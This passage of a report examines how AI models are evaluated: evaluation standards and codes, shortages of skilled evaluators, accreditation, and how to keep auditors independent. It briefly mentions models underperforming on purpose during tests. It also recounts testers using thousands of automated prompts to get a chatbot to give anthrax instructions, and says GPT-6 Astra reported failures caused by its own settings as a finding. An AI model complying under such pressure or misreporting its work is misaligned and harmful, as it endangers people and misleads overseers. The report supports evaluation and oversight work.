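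The seventh step includes a check for degraded models. A provider may serve a compressed copy or make a configuration error, so the Network tells evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large gaps. This check is sensible, but it can bias a third-party evaluator towards the developer's figure. An evaluator who looks for faults only when the scores disagree, and stops once they match, will mostly find errors that made the scores differ. Preregistration, settling the method and aims before collecting data, would limit this bias. The Network's glossary calls it best practice, but it isn't one of the steps.

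The Network has not yet settled what an evaluator with little money should do first, or whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

### What remains for an evaluator of frontier models

The document excludes most of the tests that matter for the most dangerous abilities. It doesn't cover agent tests, red-teaming, propensity tests, uplift studies, open-world evaluations or assessments that need experts to judge professional work. This leaves out UK AISI's hacking tests, METR's time horizons and Apollo Research's tests for deception. The document also doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret a result.

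An evaluator of hacking agents still needs a clear objective, held-out tasks and complete logs, and the Network expects many of its practices to apply to agents. For scaffolds, sandboxes and reliability, it refers readers to other documents, including METR's example protocol, Zhu and colleagues' checklist and NIST AI 800-2. For uplift studies, it recommends RAND's suggestions. Where it excludes red-teaming, propensity tests and expert assessments, it names no further guidance for them.

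Newer documents fill some of these gaps. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST announced a draft on uplift studies on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February 2027. NIST has also announced key practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation. In *How to Create a Benchmark*, Steunebrink (2026) recommends that people who build agent benchmarks use tasks that have real business value, are specified by experts and are hard for current models. Steunebrink also covers how to secure test environments and try out grading rubrics with human judges. This is one researcher's advice, and no standards body has adopted it.

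The lack of guidance on interpreting results may be the hardest gap to fill. The Network's steps would help an evaluator establish that an agent solves 50% of a set of hacking challenges, but a company or regulator would still have to decide whether that is dangerous. The answer depends on which challenges the agent solved, what an attacker could already do and what safeguards are in place.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is closer to this problem because it deals with real-world effects. It introduces a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals, using several tests and tools to gather data on the concepts of interest. Because the method is flexible enough for every kind of AI system, it can't also set a threshold for hacking. The framework is a draft, and comments on it closed on 6 October.

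### Appendix 3 of the EU's code

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". El Filali and Bedar note that the Act gives little detail on what this means in practice. Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, from July 2025, adds more.

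Evaluations must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The code's glossary gives examples of suitable evidence for each. For internal validity, a developer can point to large enough samples, test data kept out of training, and repeated runs under different conditions. For external validity, it can document how the test environment differs from real use. For reproducibility, it can securely release enough data, code and documentation for others to check the result, or have an outside party repeat the test.

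Appendix 3 also requires state-of-the-art elicitation. The developer must match what the relevant attackers could get out of the model, and reduce the risk that the model underperforms on purpose. But the appendix doesn't set a token budget, which strongly affects the results of hacking tests, so a regulator would have to judge in each case whether a developer had stopped too early.

Evaluators must have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. The code gives examples of suitable qualifications: a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent experience; having developed a widely used evaluation method for that risk; or three years of directly relevant work. The developer must give its evaluators enough time, computing power and access to the model. In many cases it must also bring in qualified outside evaluators.

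The Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

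These penalties are for breaking the Act, so departing from the code isn't an offence in itself. But signing makes compliance easier to show, because the Commission checks signatories mainly against the code. A company that hasn't signed has to explain how its own methods satisfy Article 55. Meta, for example, declined to sign in July 2025.

### The ISO/IEC standards

ISO and IEC have several standards on AI testing and quality, which do different jobs:

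| Standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI work | Published December 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Which qualities an AI system can have, such as robustness and transparency | Published June 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | How to apply existing software-testing standards to AI | Published 2025 |
| Other parts of the 42119 series | Verification and validation, red-teaming and systems that generate text | In development in late 2025 |

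ISO/IEC 25059 gives buyers and suppliers a shared vocabulary for describing the quality of AI systems. It extends an older model of software quality with properties that matter for AI, such as whether a person can intervene in time to prevent harm. It doesn't set pass marks, so buyers and suppliers still have to agree on how robust a product must be and how to measure it.

The 42119 series, which grew out of software testing, is closest to an evaluator's work. Part 2 helps testers plan and document tests, but a language model has no specification, so they still have to decide what counts as a correct reply. The planned parts on red-teaming and generated text apply more directly to language models.

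ISO/IEC 42001 is the standard that companies can be certified against. Anthropic, for example, announced its certification in January 2025. The standard requires an organisation to set a policy for AI, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, train staff, audit itself and correct what it finds.

An audit against ISO/IEC 42001 checks how an organisation manages its AI systems, so its result can differ from that of a test of the model. Suppose the health service with an assistant in four languages asks for both. The auditor reads the service's policies, interviews staff and checks whether they followed procedure in a few past decisions. The tester sends the assistant 300 dangerous requests in Welsh and counts the refusals. If the assistant refuses only half, the service might still pass the audit, provided it had found and recorded the problem and restricted the Welsh version.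 Another service might fail the audit because nobody is responsible for checking updates, even though its assistant refuses every dangerous request.

A buyer shouldn't read a certificate as a test result. A test applies only to the version tested, so the audit behind the certificate is better evidence of what will happen after the next update. Accreditation is a separate check of whether the certifying firm is competent.

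### The case against early standards

Evaluation methods may still be changing too fast to standardise. El Filali and Bedar argue that evaluation depends so closely on how a system is built that prescriptive rules would soon be out of date, which they see as one reason regulators leave the details open. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro and then rejected it within the year, which supports their argument. A standard that named the benchmark would have obliged companies to keep using it until a committee could revise the text.

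Fixed tests also become targets. NFHA and its co-signatories warn that developers often optimise their models for whatever an evaluation framework measures. They therefore argue for including civil rights from the start, but the warning applies equally to a standard that names particular benchmarks or a particular scaffold.

Leaving everything open also causes problems. El Filali and Bedar acknowledge that the AI Act leaves it to the companies being evaluated to define a proper evaluation. Without common terms and records, outsiders also struggle to compare results. NIST calls shared concepts and terminology essential for evaluation methods to work together. Quite simple rules could have prevented many of the gaps in the Every Eval Ever database.

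A standard can avoid much of the disagreement by leaving out the parts that change fastest. Committees could already require evaluators to record the model version, keep items used for tuning out of the final test and state the token budget. These were good practice for GSM8K-style questions and remain so for agents that work for days. The choice of benchmark and the size of the budget fit better in guidance that an agency can revise in months.

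Such rules can't guarantee a good test, though. A developer could comply fully by recording every setting of a hacking evaluation, even if the evaluation was far too easy. Someone who understands hacking would have to read the tasks to notice the problem.

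## The shortage of people who can run rigorous evaluations

Rigorous evaluation draws on several kinds of expertise. Someone who understands hacking, for example, may know little about error bars or about what a regulator needs from a report. Governments and assurance firms report that they struggle to hire people with the necessary expertise.

### The skills one evaluation needs

Suppose the health service with the four-language assistant wants to know whether the assistant calculates doses safely in Welsh. Someone trained in experiment design has to decide what "safely" means and what to compare the assistant with. A Welsh-speaking pharmacist writes the questions and the answer key. A statistician works out how many questions the test needs, and an engineer runs it and checks the logs for crashed tools. If the assistant can open patients' records, a security specialist has to keep the test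 away from real ones. Someone with audit experience then has to state only what the evidence supports, even if the client wants a stronger conclusion.

An expert in one of these fields can easily miss a fault in another. An excellent programmer may not notice that the answer key for a physics question is wrong, and a physicist may not notice that the fictional company in a hacking test shares its name with a real internet domain.

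For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 people who work in AI auditing, model evaluation, standards or training. The interviewees named three essential areas: technical skill, law and policy, and risk management. They thought it unlikely that anyone would have deep expertise in all three, and preferred a team of specialists to generalists who know a little of each. The right mix of expertise depends on the claim being tested. For example, a sociologist who knows how bias works in housing markets can help design a fairness test for a system that allocates homes, but would add little to a test of a system's hacking ability.

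An evaluation team may not know which expertise it needs until the work has started, which is an argument for including people from a broad range of fields. But a small firm can't keep a sociologist on staff for one housing client a year.

### Two communities, and buyers who can't judge them

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (July 2026) describes a field split between people from auditing, who know how to stay independent, weigh evidence and take responsibility for a written opinion, and people from AI research, who know how models fail and how to detect those failures. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, thinks neither group has yet learned enough from the other. An auditor might therefore confirm that a company followed its testing procedure without noticing that the test was useless, and a researcher might find a serious failure without reporting how much of the system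 the test covered.

Brown feels sorry for clients, who can't tell from the outside whether a firm can do the work. An impressive LinkedIn profile doesn't help much, because it doesn't show whether someone has "ever really done any of this". Large companies tend to call one of a few well-known names.

The difficulty of judging evaluators' skill could make a shortage look worse than it is, since there may be capable newcomers whom buyers can't identify. It could also cause a shortage, because clients who can't tell a careful evaluation from a careless one have little reason to pay more for the careful one, and people with the skills to do it well can earn more elsewhere.

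The work also takes a lot of skilled people's time for each client. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom about a car maker that worried its AI navigation assistant would distract drivers. No benchmark covered that risk, so her company had to help build a test. Chowdhury said that "a hundred percent of the time" she helps clients define what a good result is, and a definition written for one client may not be useful to the next.

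Fathom quotes only three practitioners, too few to show how many buyers have chosen badly, and all three work for companies that sell evaluation or related services. They know the work firsthand, but they would also benefit from a scheme that marked established firms as competent.

### What the UK's 12,500 assurance workers do

The most widely quoted workforce figures come from Britain. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies and about 12,500 workers in AI assurance. Both numbers go back to DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, for which the consultancy Frontier Economics estimated the size of the market. DSIT divides the companies into four groups:

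| Type of company | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms | 182 | 35% |
| Specialised assurance companies | 84 | 16% |
| In-house adopters | 33 | 6% |

The largest group is the developers, so many of these workers are not independent of the systems they check. DSIT puts 96% of the workforce in developers and specialised companies together, without saying how many are in each. The specialised companies contribute £0.36 billion of the market's £1.01 billion in value added, so if every worker produced the same value, they would employ roughly 4,500 people. That is 53 per company, which seems high because DSIT describes most of them as very small to medium-sized, so the true number may well be lower.

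Few of the 12,500 probably spend their days testing models. According to DSIT, assurance companies sell two kinds of product: advice, training and help with procedures, and technical tools for assessing AI systems. In its survey of 1,347 business leaders, 98% were familiar with risk assessments but only 35% with red-teaming, so most are unlikely to be buying much red-teaming.

The count also leaves out non-profits, universities and research organisations, because they don't sell commercial services. Generality Labs, the non-profit that maintains Inspect Evals, wouldn't appear in it. The 12,500 figure therefore omits some of the best evaluators, and many of the people it does cover don't run evaluations.

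Other figures suggest that the definition of assurance is broad. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* puts the country's AI employment at 86,139. If the two counts were comparable, one in seven of those people would work in assurance. The roadmap mentions 524 companies in its foreword but 161 "UK-based assurance firms" in its introduction, and doesn't explain the difference.

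In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the organisations that grew up around UK AISI with creating 12,500 jobs. That seems too generous, since DSIT published its count only a year after the institute opened, and the count includes 225 AI developers.

The forecasts need even more caution. The roadmap forecasts that the market will reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to AI adoption. At today's value per worker, that would take about 234,000 people, nearly three times the whole AI workforce of 2024. Unless each worker produces far more, probably with the help of AI, the forecast is much too high.

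### How good is the evidence of a shortage?

According to the roadmap, assurance firms struggle to find people with the full range of skills, and small firms also struggle to keep them. *DSIT’s AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step*, from the technology trade association techUK, repeated the point in June 2026 and added that the field has no agreed list of competencies or clear career paths.

These reports come from employers, and neither document gives a vacancy rate or the time it takes to fill a post to support them. An employer who can't find anyone may be offering too little. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* also doesn't include skills among the main barriers. It lists four others: differences in what buyers and sellers know, benefits that go to people other than the buyer, uncertainty about the AI market, and failure to coordinate.

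Skilled people could still be scarce despite their list, because buyers' inability to judge quality, which economists call an information problem, can keep skilled people out of the field. But the list means that training more people might not help much if customers still couldn't recognise them.

### Staff and pay at the institutes

The evidence is more specific for government institutes, which mostly do test models. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026), a New York Times article from May, puts the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) at roughly 100 employees. The institute reports over 100 technical staff on its website, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

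By the end of 2025 the institute had evaluated over 30 models in two years, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). At 15 models a year, a staff of 100 would have about six and a half person-years for each model, but the same people also build Inspect and related tools, study safeguards and alignment, and advise the government. Developers also release models unevenly over the year, so several may arrive at once with only days to test each.

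The Star reports that the US centre, CAISI, will receive about $10 million this year, while UK AISI has £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding. The article doesn't give a period for the British figure, so the two can't be compared as annual budgets. If an experienced evaluator costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

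The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and the office has to enforce a law as well as test models. METR and Apollo Research each had a few dozen people at most. The EU's code adds to the demand for such groups. One qualification it suggests is three years of relevant work, but few people can have that much experience testing AI agents because agents were hardly usable three years ago.

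Pay is a large part of the problem. UK AISI pays staff other than senior leaders up to £145,000, and The Star reports that many gave up packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies to join for what some call a "tour of duty".

The AI Security Institute's job advertisements from June 2026 show that the government will pay more for technical skill than for running the institute. *Chief Research Officer* offered £230,000 to £240,000, while *Director AISI* offered £100,000 to £162,500 to run the whole organisation. The research post also pays more than the job of leading AI policy for the department, which had a top salary of £174,000 according to Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*.

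Government hiring rules add to the difficulty. British civil servants normally get their jobs through open competition, but the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* allows temporary exceptions and gives AI as a field where the service "simply struggles to recruit". DSIT asked the Commission for help with "a genuine recruitment challenge", according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) shows that UK AISI's head of testing got a 24-month appointment through such an exception.

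Temporary posts bring people in quickly, but the institute then has to replace them. If all 100 staff had two-year posts and nobody renewed, it would need to hire 50 people a year to stay the same size. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes two more obstacles, rigid promotion structures and security clearance. Long clearance procedures can exclude experts who are new to the UK from classified discussions, even if they understand the technology best.

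Leaders have also changed often. One director left for a senior post in the parent department, and an interim director from the intelligence agency GCHQ was in charge by May 2026. The job was advertised in June, and de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as directors at the end of November.

None of this shows how often evaluators leave for AI companies. People have moved in both directions. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, while Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, came from OpenAI. In October 2026 the UK institute listed only eight openings, four of which just invited expressions of interest. A short list could mean that recruitment is going well, that there is no money for more posts, or that the institute finds people in other ways.

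Another option is to hire outside help. In *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, DSIT sought a contractor for research and evaluations. This gets work done sooner, but the contractor has to recruit from much the same small group of people.

### How people learn the work

Hardly any place teaches everything a new evaluator needs to know. A psychology degree covers measurement and experiments, a statistics degree covers error bars, and a computer science degree covers the software, but few students take many courses in all three.

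The roadmap lists several professional courses that lean towards governance and audit. The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, offers a certificate in AI governance. BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, has a foundation certificate in building AI ethically, and another course gives internal auditors practice with AI. DSIT also points to online modules on assurance from the UK's AI Standards Hub, but someone could complete all of these courses and modules without ever running a benchmark.

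Programmers have a different route. ARENA is a course of about five weeks in London for people who want to work on AI safety. It takes around 30 people at a time, and in one part they design a small evaluation and run it in Inspect. MATS, a research fellowship, pairs each fellow with an experienced mentor for about three months. More than 400 people had taken part in MATS by the end of 2025, though many worked on subjects other than evaluation, such as how models work internally. Both programmes teach engineering and research but little about law or audit.

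The two routes produce the same two communities that Fathom describes. Research by the Alan Turing Institute for the roadmap found no clear and accessible route into AI auditing. It also found that assurance firms train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive or have too little practical use. The roadmap doesn't record how many people have completed any course, and the number would be hard to interpret because a certificate in governance and a year of reading agents' transcripts prepare people very differently for the same job title.

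A firm that spends a year teaching a statistician to test agents may lose that person to an AI company that pays several times as much. The AI company then benefits from the training, so small firms have less reason to provide it. The government wants a framework of skills first, and would then consider funding courses and a professional certificate.

### Too few people, too little money or too little access

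A lack of people, of money or of access to models could explain why so few rigorous evaluations get done. One way to separate these explanations is to look for cases where only one of the three changed much.

UK AISI suddenly lost early access to new American models for 17 days in September 2026. It has no legal power to demand models, and according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked American companies to withhold new ones until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute's staff and budget were presumably much the same throughout, but they could not have secured early access.

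Lack of access affects ordinary assurance firms too. DSIT thinks it may explain why developers are the biggest suppliers of assurance, since they already have the information outsiders need. The roadmap reports that clients hold back training data and other details for commercial reasons. Even UK AISI's researchers don't learn how the leading models are trained, according to The Star.

The best example of a government unit with money but too few staff is the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which builds AI tools for the civil service. It spent £5 million of its £12 million budget in the year to March 2025. DSIT blamed mainly "delays in recruitment", according to Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025), which draws on the Financial Times. The unit had 46 employees that June, against a promised 70. It doesn't test frontier models, and slow procedures can delay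 hiring even when good candidates apply, so the case shows only that hiring can lag behind funding.

For Inspect Evals, Arcadia Impact had engineers who knew the work, but its contract was too small to keep them on it. The price of computing makes this problem worse, because a small group may have to choose between paying for another engineer and paying for another round of tests.

The main constraint therefore differs between organisations. For tests of unreleased models, it is access, because money and experienced people are no use without it. Small independent groups could do more almost at once with more money. Large institutes are more likely to be short of experienced people, and higher pay would solve only part of that. If UK AISI doubled its salaries, it could hire evaluators from METR or Apollo Research, but that would not increase the total number of independent evaluators. Hiring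 from AI companies would increase it, but would cost much more.

Only training increases the total number of people who can run rigorous evaluations, and it is slow. A government can restore access in a day and approve a budget in a few months, but someone who starts learning to evaluate agents now won't have three years' experience until the end of 2029.

### How much of the work AI can do

AI may be the quickest way to ease the shortage, since it already does much of evaluators' work. Language models grade replies, search transcripts for cheating and look for broken test items. When the New York Times visited UK AISI in May, four experts were trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. It refused their first requests, so they ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually complied.

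The people in that room had chosen the target and built the attack. Someone who knows biology also has to judge whether a recipe like that would work, because wrong steps, even if stated confidently, are much less dangerous than correct ones.

AI is less dependable when it has to run a whole study. In Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work, GPT-6 Astra reported failures as a finding when its own settings had caused them. A trained evaluator would be expected to check the empty answers first. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro divided the work between AI and people more successfully because a researcher made the final decision, but it still found fewer broken tasks than human engineers did.

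Suppose an evaluation takes 100 hours: 70 for writing code, running tests and reading logs, and 30 for choosing the question, checking the items and interpreting the result. If AI cuts the 70 hours to seven, the evaluation takes 37 hours, and the same team can do 2.7 times as many. Each evaluation still needs 30 hours of judgement, so the shortage becomes one of people who can exercise that judgement.

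Some of those 30 hours will be hard to automate even with much better models. A more capable model can't decide for Chowdhury's car maker how much distraction is acceptable. Models also prefer their own answers when grading, which is a reason not to leave a company's models to evaluate themselves. And when a system passes its evaluation and later hurts someone, a court will want to know which person or company vouched for the result.

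Automation may also make it harder to train the next evaluators. Reading transcripts is tedious, but it is how beginners learn to recognise a crashed tool or a cheating agent. UK AISI tells its analysts to read some by hand before they build a scanner. An organisation that drops this step to save time may, in a few years, have nobody on its staff who can tell when the scanner is wrong.

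## How evaluators are vetted and kept independent

Clients who can't judge an evaluator's skill can rely on someone else to check it, as people do with most things they buy. Shoppers buying an electric kettle, for example, see only a mark on the box, but the kettle has been tested against a standard that sets how hot the handle may get and how to measure it. A laboratory boils water in sample kettles and measures the handles by that method. An accreditor checks the laboratory by looking at its calibration records, questioning its staff and watching them run a test.

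Accreditation always has a scope, so a laboratory can't use its accreditation for kettles as proof that it can test parachutes. In AI, the full chain exists for checking how companies manage their systems, but not for testing the models:

| Link | Electric kettles | How a company manages AI | What a model can or will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Safety limits and a way to measure them | ISO/IEC 42001 | Guidance and partial standards, without agreed limits |
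| Body that checks against it | Test laboratory | Certification firm | Government institutes, non-profits and companies |
| Accreditor | National accreditation body | National accreditation body | No settled method to check evaluators against |

### What accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 covers

UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, checks the firms that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. It uses ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. In autumn 2025, the first seven firms, including BSI, LRQA and the American firm Schellman, were close to finishing the process, and 12 more had applied. UKAS assessors were watching the firms' auditors at work in Britain, the United States, China and India.

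These audits don't test models, so the assessors never see whether a firm's auditors could test one. A firm can meet the requirements for accreditation without ever having run a benchmark.

An accreditor could in principle assess AI testers under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for test laboratories, which requires a laboratory to show that its methods are valid and its results dependable. Competent laboratories will get nearly the same result when they measure the temperature of a kettle handle. AI test results can differ much more, as when two respectable harnesses gave LLaMA 65B scores 15 points apart on the same exam questions. Until evaluators settle such differences for at least some tests, an accreditor has little basis for judging them.

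### Certifying a person, a method or a firm

The UK government's 2025 roadmap for AI assurance considered three ways to assure quality. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, gives the arguments for and against each.

The government could professionalise AI auditing. Auditors would take a course and earn a certificate, or a regulated industry body would assess their skills and put them on a register. Clients could then see what a firm's employees know, and newcomers would have a career path. But somebody would have to design the qualifications while the field is still changing, and the government thought it might be premature to set up a regulated body and a professional standard.

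Process certification applies to a method, such as a bias audit or a performance test. It could make assessments more consistent fairly quickly. It could also be too expensive for small firms, as the government had seen with the certification of cyber-security products. A certified method may also soon be out of date.

In the third model, UKAS would accredit the whole firm, checking its competence, impartiality and consistency. This gives clients one mark to look for, but it depends on technical standards that are still few and narrow.

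Each vetting model leaves a gap that another could fill. A well-qualified evaluator may work for a firm that pressures her to soften her findings. A sound method for testing chatbots may give poor results on an agent, and an accredited firm may send a beginner. A client with a lot at stake would want the evaluator, the method and the firm all checked, which is the most expensive option.

According to techUK's *One year on* (2026), the IT institute BCS chairs the consortium promised in the roadmap, and DSIT supports it. In late September 2026 the consortium was still working on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that developers need to give assurance firms. The field still had no professional body to set and uphold standards. The £11 million innovation fund seems to be late. The government had planned to take the first applications in spring 2026,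 but in September techUK was still asking what the fund should prioritise when it opened. The National Physical Laboratory has launched a Centre for AI Measurement, which may do more than a code of ethics can to supply the missing standards.

It is less clear how Britain's change of government in 2026 has affected the programme. DSIT was still supporting the consortium in late September. But techUK's account doesn't mention the change, and techUK leads the consortium's industry group, so the account is weak evidence of what the new ministers will fund.

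### California's two laws

California wrote the vetting of AI auditors into law on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), AB 1405 requires a state agency to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit". SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, a higher grade of auditor.

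*SB 813* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), an official analysis from July, describes the bill before its final amendments. A new commission, due by 1 July 2027, would write a minimum standard covering what state law requires and an advanced standard for systems that go well beyond the law, and would review both every year. Verification organisations would apply the advanced standard. To become a verification organisation, an auditor would have to show that it could assess a system's safety and reliability in operation, identify foreseeable risks, and judge whether the system needs continued monitoring. The bill did not specify a degree or number of years of experience as proof of these abilities.

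The commission would also set procedures for suspending auditors, on grounds including misstatements in reports, poor records and conflicts of interest that impair independence. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405's registry comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, a summary of the bill's March version, lists bans on conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure, and a system for reporting misconduct.

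The laws regulate who may audit but don't require any developer to hire an auditor. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that she sees them as a first step towards a system with more required audits.

The law as signed also defines a covered audit narrowly, as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. A group that only measures how well a model can hack may fall outside this definition. If so, the registry would leave out the evaluators whose skill is hardest for a client to judge.

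### The White House Accord

The most immediate demand comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers each company should have: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three layers. The Accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

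The White House published the first dates on 3 December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the AI companies are to hire their outside auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January. No deadline has been given for the auditors to finish.

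Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards for the controls they will check. The companies also set those standards internally and choose their own auditors, and nobody checks the auditors.

The job is also vaguely defined. The Accord calls for someone to assess whether controls work, which is an audit. Under the December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies would hire someone "to monitor model safety", which sounds more like continuous testing. An accountancy firm might do the audit well but the testing badly.

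Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. In Desai's example, an evaluator accepts a narrow scope and writes a favourable report, which customers mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited audits and would gain if buyers insisted on accreditation, but the objection is still correct. Desai also concedes that neither assurance professionals nor technical evaluators are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

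Other schemes ask for more than the Accord, but only the European Union's code gives concrete examples of experience:

| Scheme | What it asks of an evaluator | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | For example, a doctorate, a widely used evaluation method, or three years of relevant work | Published July 2025 |
| California AB 1405 | Registration, and compliance with the registry's standards | Registry due by 1 January 2029 |
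| California SB 813 | Demonstrated expertise in judging systems that exceed the legal minimum (July version) | Signed September 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits that follow generally accepted standards, and disclosure of conflicts | Passed by the legislature in spring 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | A federal licence, with qualifications for a new centre to set | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| White House Accord | Independence, without a definition | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

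The Illinois bill requires large developers to hire an auditor every year, and the federal draft would require a licensed auditor twice a year. Financial audits have "generally accepted" standards, but an Illinois auditor would have to decide which practices for testing dangerous abilities count as generally accepted.

### Who chooses, who pays and who grants access

Developers usually choose and pay their own evaluators and decide what the evaluators may see. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) add that companies that make and sell AI help design the evaluations, which then serve as marketing and as evidence for or against regulation.

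Letting developers choose their evaluator can distort results, even if every evaluator is honest and can defend its method. Suppose a model fails a safety test 20% of the time, and five firms differ in how strictly they grade, so their results vary around 20% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A developer that knows from past reports which firm is the most lenient can hire that firm and will get a failure rate of about 14% on average.

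An evaluator paid by the developer has an added reason to be lenient, because it may not be hired again after a harsh report. Evaluators that take no money, such as some non-profits, have much the same reason if they depend on seeing models before release, because a developer could stop inviting them.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they fear that findings could reveal trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, since a thorough evaluator will learn things that competitors would like to know. But a company with a veto can also use it to remove embarrassing findings. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for regulation is narrower. It would require evaluators to keep details such as a model's size and architecture confidential, but would otherwise let them publish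 criticism, including of how the developer behaved during the review.

An evaluator with no ties to developers can still face doubts about its independence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some groups for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and time available. Its donors have funded much of the work on AI risk. A group with such funding has no reason to please a developer, but sceptics may suspect it of wanting to find danger.

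### Proposed remedies

More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. They say a developer shouldn't own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. They also ask companies to bring in several organisations and let them say where they disagree. That would help with the lenient firm in the example, because readers would also see the other firms' results.

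These conditions still let the developer choose and pay its auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would take over both roles. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards and, as a neutral intermediary, assign one to each audit. It would also collect fees from AI companies that opt in and use the money to support auditors, including new ones.

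The simplest neutral way to choose an auditor is at random, and there is some evidence for it from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment made all three changes together, it doesn't show that random assignment alone would be enough.

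Drawing evaluators at random is also difficult in AI because the pool may be small. If only four groups can test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, and two of them have worked for its developer, the clearinghouse could choose only between the other two. Someone would also have to judge which evaluators specialize in the right field. Because joining would be voluntary, the companies that most need an independent audit could stay out unless customers or a law pushed them to join.

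A federal body could come under political pressure too. The Federation of American Scientists expects recent Supreme Court decisions to erode the independence of federal agencies, so it wants private auditors to do the work under government oversight. But whoever controls the clearinghouse could still influence which auditors get accredited.

Legal protection would help people who test a product without an invitation, because the company can suspend their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of use. Since 2024, researchers have asked AI companies for a "safe harbour", a promise to do neither to people who test in good faith and report problems responsibly. Evaluators under contract need a right to publish unfavourable findings, whatever their contract says. Business groups in California want auditors to face legal consequences for negligence. This is compatible with protecting evaluators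 if the protection covers honest findings but not careless work, though courts would sometimes have to decide between the two.

### Access is not evidence

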